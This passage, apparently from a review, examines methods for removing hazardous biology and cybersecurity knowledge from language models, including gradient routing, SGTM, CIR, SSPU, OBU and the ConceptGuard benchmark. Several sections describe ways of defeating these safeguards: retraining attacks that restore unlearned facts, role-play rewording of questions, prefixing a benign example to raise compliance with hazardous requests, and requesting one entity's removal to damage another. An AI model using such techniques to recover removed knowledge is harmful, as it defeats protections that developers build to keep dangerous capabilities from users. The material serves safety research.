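Most studies of overlap and damage compare different texts within one model. Zhao and colleagues varied the forget set, but their high-overlap images were also the ones the network had memorised most. Shah and colleagues and *What Should LLMs Forget* also used whatever overlap each model already had, and other studies varied the unlearning algorithm. In all of these studies, something other than the model's overlap could explain the result. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with different degrees of overlap between biology and everything else, and kept the texts and algorithms the same. They did this by repurposing a training method designed for removing knowledge.

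### Gradient routing

During ordinary training, every text can change every weight. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), chosen texts can change only a chosen part of the network. In its simplest form, the change to weight $\theta_j$ after training on text $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta_j = -\eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the text may change that weight and 0 if not. The whole network still takes part in predicting the text. After training, the developer deletes the chosen part, and ideally the knowledge goes with it.

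Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially damaged the whole model. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of biology by training it on two of the papers. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on the biology papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

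### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The 2024 method applied its masks to activations in a few layers, which disturbed the training of other weights and still let some of the routed text change weights outside the chosen part. SGTM instead masks the weights' gradients in every layer.

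They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training then treated articles in three ways:

| Articles | Part of the network that makes the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
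| A random 10% of the others | Network with the reserved weights set to zero | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% of the others | Whole network | All |

The procedure in the top row confines what the model learns from biology articles to the reserved weights. The one in the middle row trains the rest of the network to work without those weights. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero.

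They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
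|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they used the freed training steps to train on other articles. SGTM removed the most biology. It lost less of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but far more than the weak filter did.

The removal was also hard to reverse. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology articles mixed with other articles, the SGTM model needed 350 steps to match the ordinary model's loss on biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with RMU needed 50 steps.

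### The six models and three unlearning methods

Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved weights in place and used SGTM only to reduce overlap. They trained six models with the same design as Shilov and colleagues', each on Wikipedia for the same number of steps. They applied SGTM in the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and trained normally before that. Biology was the forget set. Medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment formed an "adjacent" set, and all other subjects formed the retain set.

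Biology became more separate from the other two sets as masking increased, according to all three overlap scores (VES, MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance). The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models fall into two groups of three. Although training had treated the adjacent and retain sets alike, they also moved apart, by only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did.

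The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without telling the methods how the models had been trained. One was RMU. Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA) and Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) minimise these losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \text{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\text{CE}_w(\text{forget}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{WDR}} = \text{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

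CE is the usual prediction loss, and the subscript $w$ means that tokens the model predicts confidently count for more. WGA trains against biology text. WDR trains the model to move its $n$ weights away from their original values $\theta_{0,i}$ while it continues to train on retain text.

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models when their loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third on average. The table shows how many times larger the rise in loss on other text was for the model without masking than for the most disentangled models.

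| Method | Cost on retain text | Cost on adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping standard errors | Higher, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The result is clearest with WGA. At every level of forgetting, the model trained without masking lost the most performance on retain text, and the six models split into the same two groups as in the overlap scores. If only the amount of masking mattered, a steadier improvement from 0% to 100% masking would be more likely than a jump where the overlap also jumps.

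The one exception for RMU is the model with 20% masking, which did about as well on retain text as the disentangled group. RMU also lost only around a hundredth as much general knowledge as WDR, so switching from WDR to RMU would preserve far more of it than disentangling the model. WDR may benefit least from separation because its loss includes no biology text and so can't target biology specifically.

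The results on adjacent subjects matter more for dual-use science, because these subjects are closest to the knowledge being removed and none of the methods trained on them. On these subjects, the advantage is clear only for WGA. Wybitul and colleagues suggest that RMU reduced performance on adjacent text too little for the experiment to rank the models.

### Whether overlap caused the difference

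Wybitul and colleagues conclude that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. They acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking may also alter other properties of a model.

One such property is where the knowledge is stored. SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues used similar masks to control where facts are stored. An unlearning method may do less damage when its target is compact, even without information about the target's location. Lee and colleagues found weak evidence against this, since training the weights that stored the facts gave no better trade-off than training other weights, but they didn't vary how concentrated the facts were.

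The experiment also can't separate the effects of overlap in directions from those of overlap in weights. Masking acts on the weights, while the three scores compare activations at the final layer. Both kinds of overlap probably fell together, and either could explain the smaller tradeoff.

A more worrying possibility is that the masked models had learned less biology to begin with. Shilov and colleagues found that even with the reserved weights in place, their fully masked model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute (a compute penalty of 85%). Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting loss, so a rise of 0.4 may represent different amounts of lost knowledge in different models. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Weak knowledge may be easier to disrupt, but a model with little biology knowledge left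 may have to lose general language ability before its loss rises that far.

The timing of the masking could also matter. In the model with 60% masking, biology articles changed the unreserved weights only during the first 40% of training. Any biology knowledge in those weights could have faded over the remaining 60%, as a suppressed feature did in Samanta and colleagues' toy networks when training continued on the other features.

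Two further experiments could test these explanations. The first would repeat the six-model experiment with looser masks, which would make the models' starting knowledge more equal. Shilov and colleagues cut the penalty on biology from 85% to 30% by loosening the masks, and deletion still removed most of the biology. The second would train ordinary models, without masks, on less biology late in training. If unlearning were just as easy in those models, weak or old knowledge would be a better explanation than overlap.

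The sample is also small. Wybitul and colleagues used five random seeds for the unlearning runs but trained only one model at each level of masking. If the models' order were random, all three disentangled models would beat all three others one time in 20. Agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same six models.

The models are also far smaller than current ones, and the researchers measured only prediction loss, not how the models answered questions. They list a batch size of 16 passages, compared with 512 in the original work. If 16 was the full batch and not one processor's share, each model saw only about 160 million tokens, less than a twentieth of the Wikipedia text.

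Even so, this is the best evidence available that overlap causes damage, because the texts and algorithms can't explain the differences between the models. It also agrees with the proof in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that similarity increases the damage in linear models. The factor of 4 is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

### Absorption of unlabelled text

Gradient routing often affects more text than the developer labels. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps:

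1. Training on the labelled text creates features in the chosen part of the network that are useful for a broader subject.
2. Those features also help to predict related text that has no label, which reduces the error on it.
3. With less error left to correct, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

In one test, researchers routed only the token " California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

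Shilov and colleagues measured absorption with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

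They also found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, as expected from the three steps. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so their size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw a similar benefit with more realistic data. They trained models with 800 million parameters, with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When half of the labels were missing, the model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through, because the filter kept all the unlabelled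 text. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but say they haven't tested this directly.

If absorption works the same way for hazardous text, a developer wouldn't need to find every dangerous document. Training on the documents that were found could lead the model to store what it learns from the missed ones in the same removable weights. However, the labels in these tests were missing at random. A real classifier may miss a whole category, such as documents in an unfamiliar style, and Roland and colleagues leave that case to future work. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses monitors with systematic blind spots, but it studies behaviour learned from rewards, not scientific knowledge.

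Absorption could also draw benign science into the reserved weights. Textbook virology is probably at least as close to a restricted virology report as Oregon is to California, so these weights might store both, and deleting them would remove both. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is why their adjacent and retain sets diverged, since articles on medicine or chemistry contain unlabelled biology. Absorption may also partly explain why SGTM lost more of the neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did.

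### Biology as a whole and hazardous biology

All six models separate biology from other subjects, and the forget set includes both photosynthesis and pathogens. The experiment therefore can't show whether training could separate hazardous biology from the rest of biology, or how much damage that would prevent.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that split, using three much larger models. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight experts to each layer and used gradient masks so that the WMDP biology papers trained only the new experts. They then deleted those experts and applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 83.2% to 32.4% and MMLU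 accuracy from 82.4% to 77.2%.

Much of the MMLU loss was in ordinary biology and medicine. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss across the three models. That works out to a drop of about 20 points or more in those subjects, compared with less than 3 points in the others. On Gemma 4, accuracy in the ten subjects was 59.8% after the new method and 60.4% after ordinary RMU, so the separate experts did not protect benign biology any better.

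Jin and colleagues used educational web text as their general data, so their training did nothing specific to protect ordinary virology. A closer test would reserve some weights for hazardous papers and switch them off while training the rest of the network on textbook virology. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap substantially. If this training barely reduced the overlap between hazardous and ordinary virology, that would support their warning.

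## Removal methods that spare the shared directions

Only a developer who trains a model from scratch can train it to have less overlap. For finished models, several recent methods leave the overlap in place. They estimate which directions hazardous and ordinary text share, and keep the weight changes from acting on those directions.

### An example in three dimensions

Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the activation vector that a hazardous text sends into a weight matrix $W$, and let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the unlearning loss at the matrix's output. One training step changes the matrix by

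$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\mathbf{g}\,\mathbf{a}^{\mathsf T}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. As in linear regression, the effect on another text depends on a dot product. If that text's activation is $\mathbf{h}$, the matrix's output changes by

$$\Delta W\,\mathbf{h} = -\eta\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{g}$$

Suppose the activations consist of three numbers, which represent general virus biology, a restricted detail and a classroom detail. A restricted report has $\mathbf{a} = (3, 1, 0)$ and a textbook passage has $\mathbf{r} = (3, 0, 1)$. Then $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a} = 10$ and $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r} = 9$, so the step changes the textbook's output 90% as much as the report's. If we set the shared number to zero before computing the step, $\mathbf{a}' = (0, 1, 0)$ replaces $\mathbf{a}$. Then $\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{a} = 1$ and $\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{r} = 0$, so the textbook's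 output doesn't change and the report's output changes a tenth as much as before, which a larger step can make up for.

Here the projection removes the shared direction only from the update, so the model keeps its general knowledge of virus biology. Projecting that direction out of the activations would delete it from the model. In real activations the shared directions aren't labelled, and the methods differ mainly in how they find them.

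### Collapsing the common directions

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) first compared updates for forgetting two harmless facts. The update for "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". The activations for the two sentences were very similar, and the gradients somewhat less so. Most of the update therefore acted on what both sentences share, such as the idea of a capital.

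Their method, CIR, removes the most common directions from the activations before computing each update:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{m}})\,\hat{\mathbf{m}}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{\text{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{p}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{m}}$ is the direction of the average activation, and the $\mathbf{p}_i$ are the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The method does the same to the gradients. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and any number between 12 and 48 worked about as well.

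CIR assumes that whatever many texts share is irrelevant to the fact being removed. Sondej and Yang got the best results when they computed the components from the forget texts, so the method spares what the hazardous facts have in common. That probably includes much ordinary virology, but it could also include a hazardous theme.

The unlearning loss works on the outputs of the MLP layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{ReLU}(\mathbf{o}\cdot\mathbf{o}_{\text{orig}})}{\text{average of } \lVert\mathbf{o}_{\text{orig}}\rVert^2}$$

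where $\mathbf{o}$ is a layer's current output on a forget text and $\mathbf{o}_{\text{orig}}$ is its original output. Training pushes the new output until it no longer points the old way. This worked best in layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. A loss on the final answer stopped the model from recalling a fact but not from recognising it in a multiple-choice question.

The researchers built the forget set from 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, turning each into three simple sentences. The retain texts were web pages on biology or computing. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model for 100 rounds on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%. They report that, after this retraining attack, CIR reduced accuracy by over 30 times as much as the best baseline, Circuit Breakers, which also disrupts a model's internal activations.

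Such a ratio is hard to interpret when the baseline achieves almost nothing. The abstract on the NeurIPS conference page for *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR) gives a ratio of 30 for biology but only 6 for cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang also report 30 times less damage to general performance, but this seems to reflect their stopping rules. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1% but allowed a 3% rise for the baselines, because at 0.1% no baseline had lowered accuracy by more than one point. Loss on Wikipedia text is also a poor measure of damage to ordinary virology knowledge, because virology makes up a tiny part of that text.

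Sondej and Yang did 50 unlearning runs and followed each with the same attack. The attack restored accuracy at most to the level it had reached when the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting before this point survived the attack, but later forgetting could usually be reversed. Their explanation is that the later forgetting damaged shared directions, and that training on the attacker's texts repairs the damage because those texts use the same directions. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models.

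Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) developed the idea further in *RepSelect* and tested it on biohazardous knowledge and abusive language in four model families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. The reduction in accuracy that remained after retraining was 4 to 50 times as large as with the strongest of five baselines, which included RMU.

### Using a feature dictionary to choose the directions

CIR treats frequency as a sign of irrelevance. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses SAE features to choose directions in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Its method, SSPU, compares how strongly each layer 3 feature activates on the WMDP cybersecurity texts and on Wikitext. The directions of the features most specific to cybersecurity span a "relevant" subspace, and those of the features least active on cybersecurity texts span an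 "irrelevant" one.

Training then resembles RMU with two changes. The random target for forget text lies in the irrelevant subspace, and the loss includes a penalty on weight changes outside the relevant one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{p}\left\lVert (I - UU^{\mathsf T})(p - p_0)\right\rVert^2$$

where $p_0$ and $p$ are the original and current weights and the columns of $U$ span the relevant subspace.

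| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.59% | 56.83% | 43.75% |
| Adding −200 times one cybersecurity feature's direction to the residual stream | 29.94% | 35.79% | 0.00% |
| RMU | 27.13% | 56.00% | 39.80% |
| SSPU | 23.91% | 55.55% | 42.08% |

SSPU and RMU both brought the model's accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the gap between them is weak evidence of a difference in remaining knowledge. SSPU held up better when Wang and colleagues rewrote the questions as role play, stories or hypothetical scenarios. Its accuracy stayed at or below 25%, while the model with the added feature direction recovered to 33–42%.

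The restriction on the update is loose. SSPU used 1,024 features, whose directions could span 44% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma's residual stream. Even a random direction would then have about 44% of its squared length inside the relevant subspace. The retain text was again Wikitext and the retention tests were general, so the results don't show whether the model could still explain how to secure a network.

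### Pairs of harmful and benign requests

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,583 pairs of requests covering 68 concepts, such as encryption, social engineering and chemical synthesis. Both requests in a pair involve the same concept, but one is harmful and the other benign. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on answers to both, then used four common unlearning methods to remove the harmful answers. A language model rated the results for harmfulness and helpfulness, and the separation score is helpfulness minus harmfulness. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

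| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Benign half, plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

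The best unlearning method achieved half the separation of a model never exposed to the harmful answers. RMU did better in larger Qwen models, scoring 0.26, 0.37 and 0.53 at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the untrained models' scores also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38.

Results depended more on the concept and model than on the method. In Llama, encryption, social engineering and telecommunications were the three best-separated concepts under every method. Automation was among the three worst in Llama, but among the three best in the smallest Qwen model under three of the four methods. A concept that separates well in one model therefore may not separate well in another.

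The benchmark measures behaviour, and training a model to refuse beat every unlearning method on it. The model had also learned the harmful answers recently, through fine-tuning, and they may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism. They also warn that an older model wrote the harmful answers and a newer one the benign answers, so a method could separate the two by style.

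### Protecting matched benign prompts

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used ConceptGuard's benign requests to define what an edit must spare. The method, OBU, passes them through the model and collects the activations $\mathbf{h}$ that enter a weight matrix. It then finds the directions that account for a chosen share of their average squared length, usually 95%. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, the edited matrix is

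$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\mathsf T})$$

If an activation lies entirely within the protected directions, $(I - VV^{\mathsf T})\,\mathbf{h} = 0$, so the matrix gives the same output as before. This guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 5%, and new benign requests may have more than 5% outside the protected directions.

In one version, called Projected LoRA, $\Delta W$ comes from gradient ascent on the WMDP cybersecurity texts. It changes only the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers. The table shows the effect on four small models. The last two columns give the share of ConceptGuard's hazardous requests that each model answered.

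| Model | WMDP cyber, before | After | MMLU, before | After | Hazardous requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% | 48.0% | 73.9% | 72.9% | 22.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% | 42.1% | 58.0% | 58.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% | 28.1% | 52.4% | 32.3% | 78.0% | 66.9% |

Qwen became much more likely to refuse but still answered nearly as many WMDP questions correctly as before. SmolLM, which had rarely refused before, barely changed. Only Granite lost much cybersecurity knowledge, and it lost about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusal and doesn't erase the facts.

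All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the matched benign requests, just as often as the untreated models did. However, this measures only whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct. Resistance to retraining is equally hard to judge. Qwen's WMDP score didn't recover during 100 steps of fine-tuning, but unlearning had lowered it by only about one point.

OBU edits late layers partly because of where Ronchetti argues that hazardous and benign requests diverge. In this account, paired requests share much of their representation in the early and middle layers, which handle vocabulary and general concepts, and separate in deeper layers, which take in the whole context. Ronchetti bases this mostly on earlier research on transformers, but also measured the size of the benign subspace using 100 benign requests. It took up 11.7% of the dimensions in the first quarter of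 the layers and 8.0% in the last.

That figure measures how varied the benign activations are, not how far they are from the hazardous ones, so both groups could shrink into the same few directions. The trend also depends on where the activations are measured. In Gemma's residual stream, with 500 requests, the benign subspace grew from 61 dimensions at layer 17 to 468 at layer 25. A direct test would compute how much of each hazardous activation lies outside the benign subspace at each layer.

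Even if the claim is true, late layers may be a poor place to remove facts. Models seem to retrieve many facts much earlier, and CIR worked best in layers 6 to 12. Once the model has retrieved a fact, a late edit can still change whether it answers, which would explain why OBU affected refusals so much more than multiple-choice scores.

### Overlap between things that look unrelated

Matched benign requests protect only the knowledge that someone thought to include. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied damage to entities that a reviewer might never connect with the one being removed. (This is not the team that made WMDP.) They compared the model's representations of entity names, after rescaling to remove the directions that all names share, and selected pairs with a cosine of at least 0.9 in at least one layer. They removed the model's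 knowledge of one entity in each pair and tested its knowledge of the other.

Across two models and three domains, including medical terms, knowledge of the overlapping entities fell by an average of 0.331 on a scale from 0 to 1, while knowledge of unrelated entities fell by 0.082. When the researchers removed the same number of random entities, the drops were 0.052 for the overlapping entities and 0.027 for the unrelated ones. The paired names had few letters in common and only moderately similar meanings, so a check of the text alone would miss many of the pairs. Someone could request the removal of one entity to damage the model's knowledge of another.

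The comparison matches the number of removed entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, which could explain part of the difference. The overlap also depends on context. In a sample of 30 pairs, the average cosine was 0.9996 for the names alone but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs.

Li and colleagues propose a defence that identifies the endangered entities beforehand and retrains the model on them afterwards. If $\mathbf{g}_V$ is the gradient for restoring a protected entity and $\mathbf{g}_U$ the one for restoring a removed entity, the defence uses

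$$\mathbf{g}_V - \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{g}_V\cdot\mathbf{g}_U}{\lVert\mathbf{g}_U\rVert^2}\right)\mathbf{g}_U$$

which takes out the part of the repair that would also bring back the removed entity. The defence also trains the two representations to move apart. In Llama, it raised the average score of the protected entities from 0.42 to 0.78, close to the original 0.84. But the removed entities also rose, from 0.40 to 0.56, which undid about two fifths of the removal.

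### The dilemma of shared content

All of these methods rely on the hazardous knowledge being outside the directions they spare. In the three-dimensional example, the edit responds only to the number for the restricted detail. If the restricted answer depends on that number, the edit can remove the answer cleanly. If the answer depends on general virus biology, the edit can still block it on texts like $(3, 1, 0)$. But a question worded like the textbook, with activation $(3, 0, 1)$, gets the same output as before, so the model can still give the restricted answer.

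Granite's results fit this possibility. Ronchetti also tested a version of OBU that edits the weights in a single calculation, and varied how much of the benign activity it protected. The table gives the losses as shares of above-chance accuracy.

| Benign activity protected | WMDP cybersecurity lost | MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 64% |
| 95% | 52% | 41% |
| 99% | 18% | 16% |

The edit removed less hazardous knowledge when it spared more of the shared directions, and the loss of hazardous knowledge stayed close to the loss in MMLU performance. But MMLU covers many subjects, so this may only show that the edit was crude.

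A test on Qwen supports the same conclusion. Placing one benign question and answer before a hazardous request raised the untreated model's compliance rate from 17.9% to 37.4%. After Projected LoRA, the same addition raised it from 1.5% to 15.8%, so benign context still gave access to much of what the edit had blocked. With a version of the method that left out the projection, the model complied with at most 0.6% of hazardous requests after benign examples. Ronchetti suggests that this version had also damaged the model's ability to process the benign examples.

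CIR provides the best evidence that hazardous facts can lie outside the shared directions. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions while barely changing the loss on general text, and retraining on related facts didn't undo the drop in accuracy. If the facts had depended entirely on shared directions, an update that avoided those directions should have had little effect.

A different weakness of clean deletion is that the model keeps the knowledge underlying what was deleted. A language model that retains all of ordinary virology might be able to relearn a restricted fact from a short hint, or work it out. Jang and colleagues restored bird features in a classifier retrained without birds, which is some evidence that such underlying knowledge can survive.

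How much this matters depends on whether the model can derive the deleted fact from what it still knows. A model can recalculate 17 × 24 after forgetting the answer, but it can't deduce the capital of France from the idea of a capital. Restricted virology presumably contains facts of both kinds. CIR's forget set consists of short statements of single facts, and the attack retrains the model on other statements like them. A harder test would give the treated model an ordinary virology textbook and time to reason, then count how many of the deleted facts it could reconstruct.
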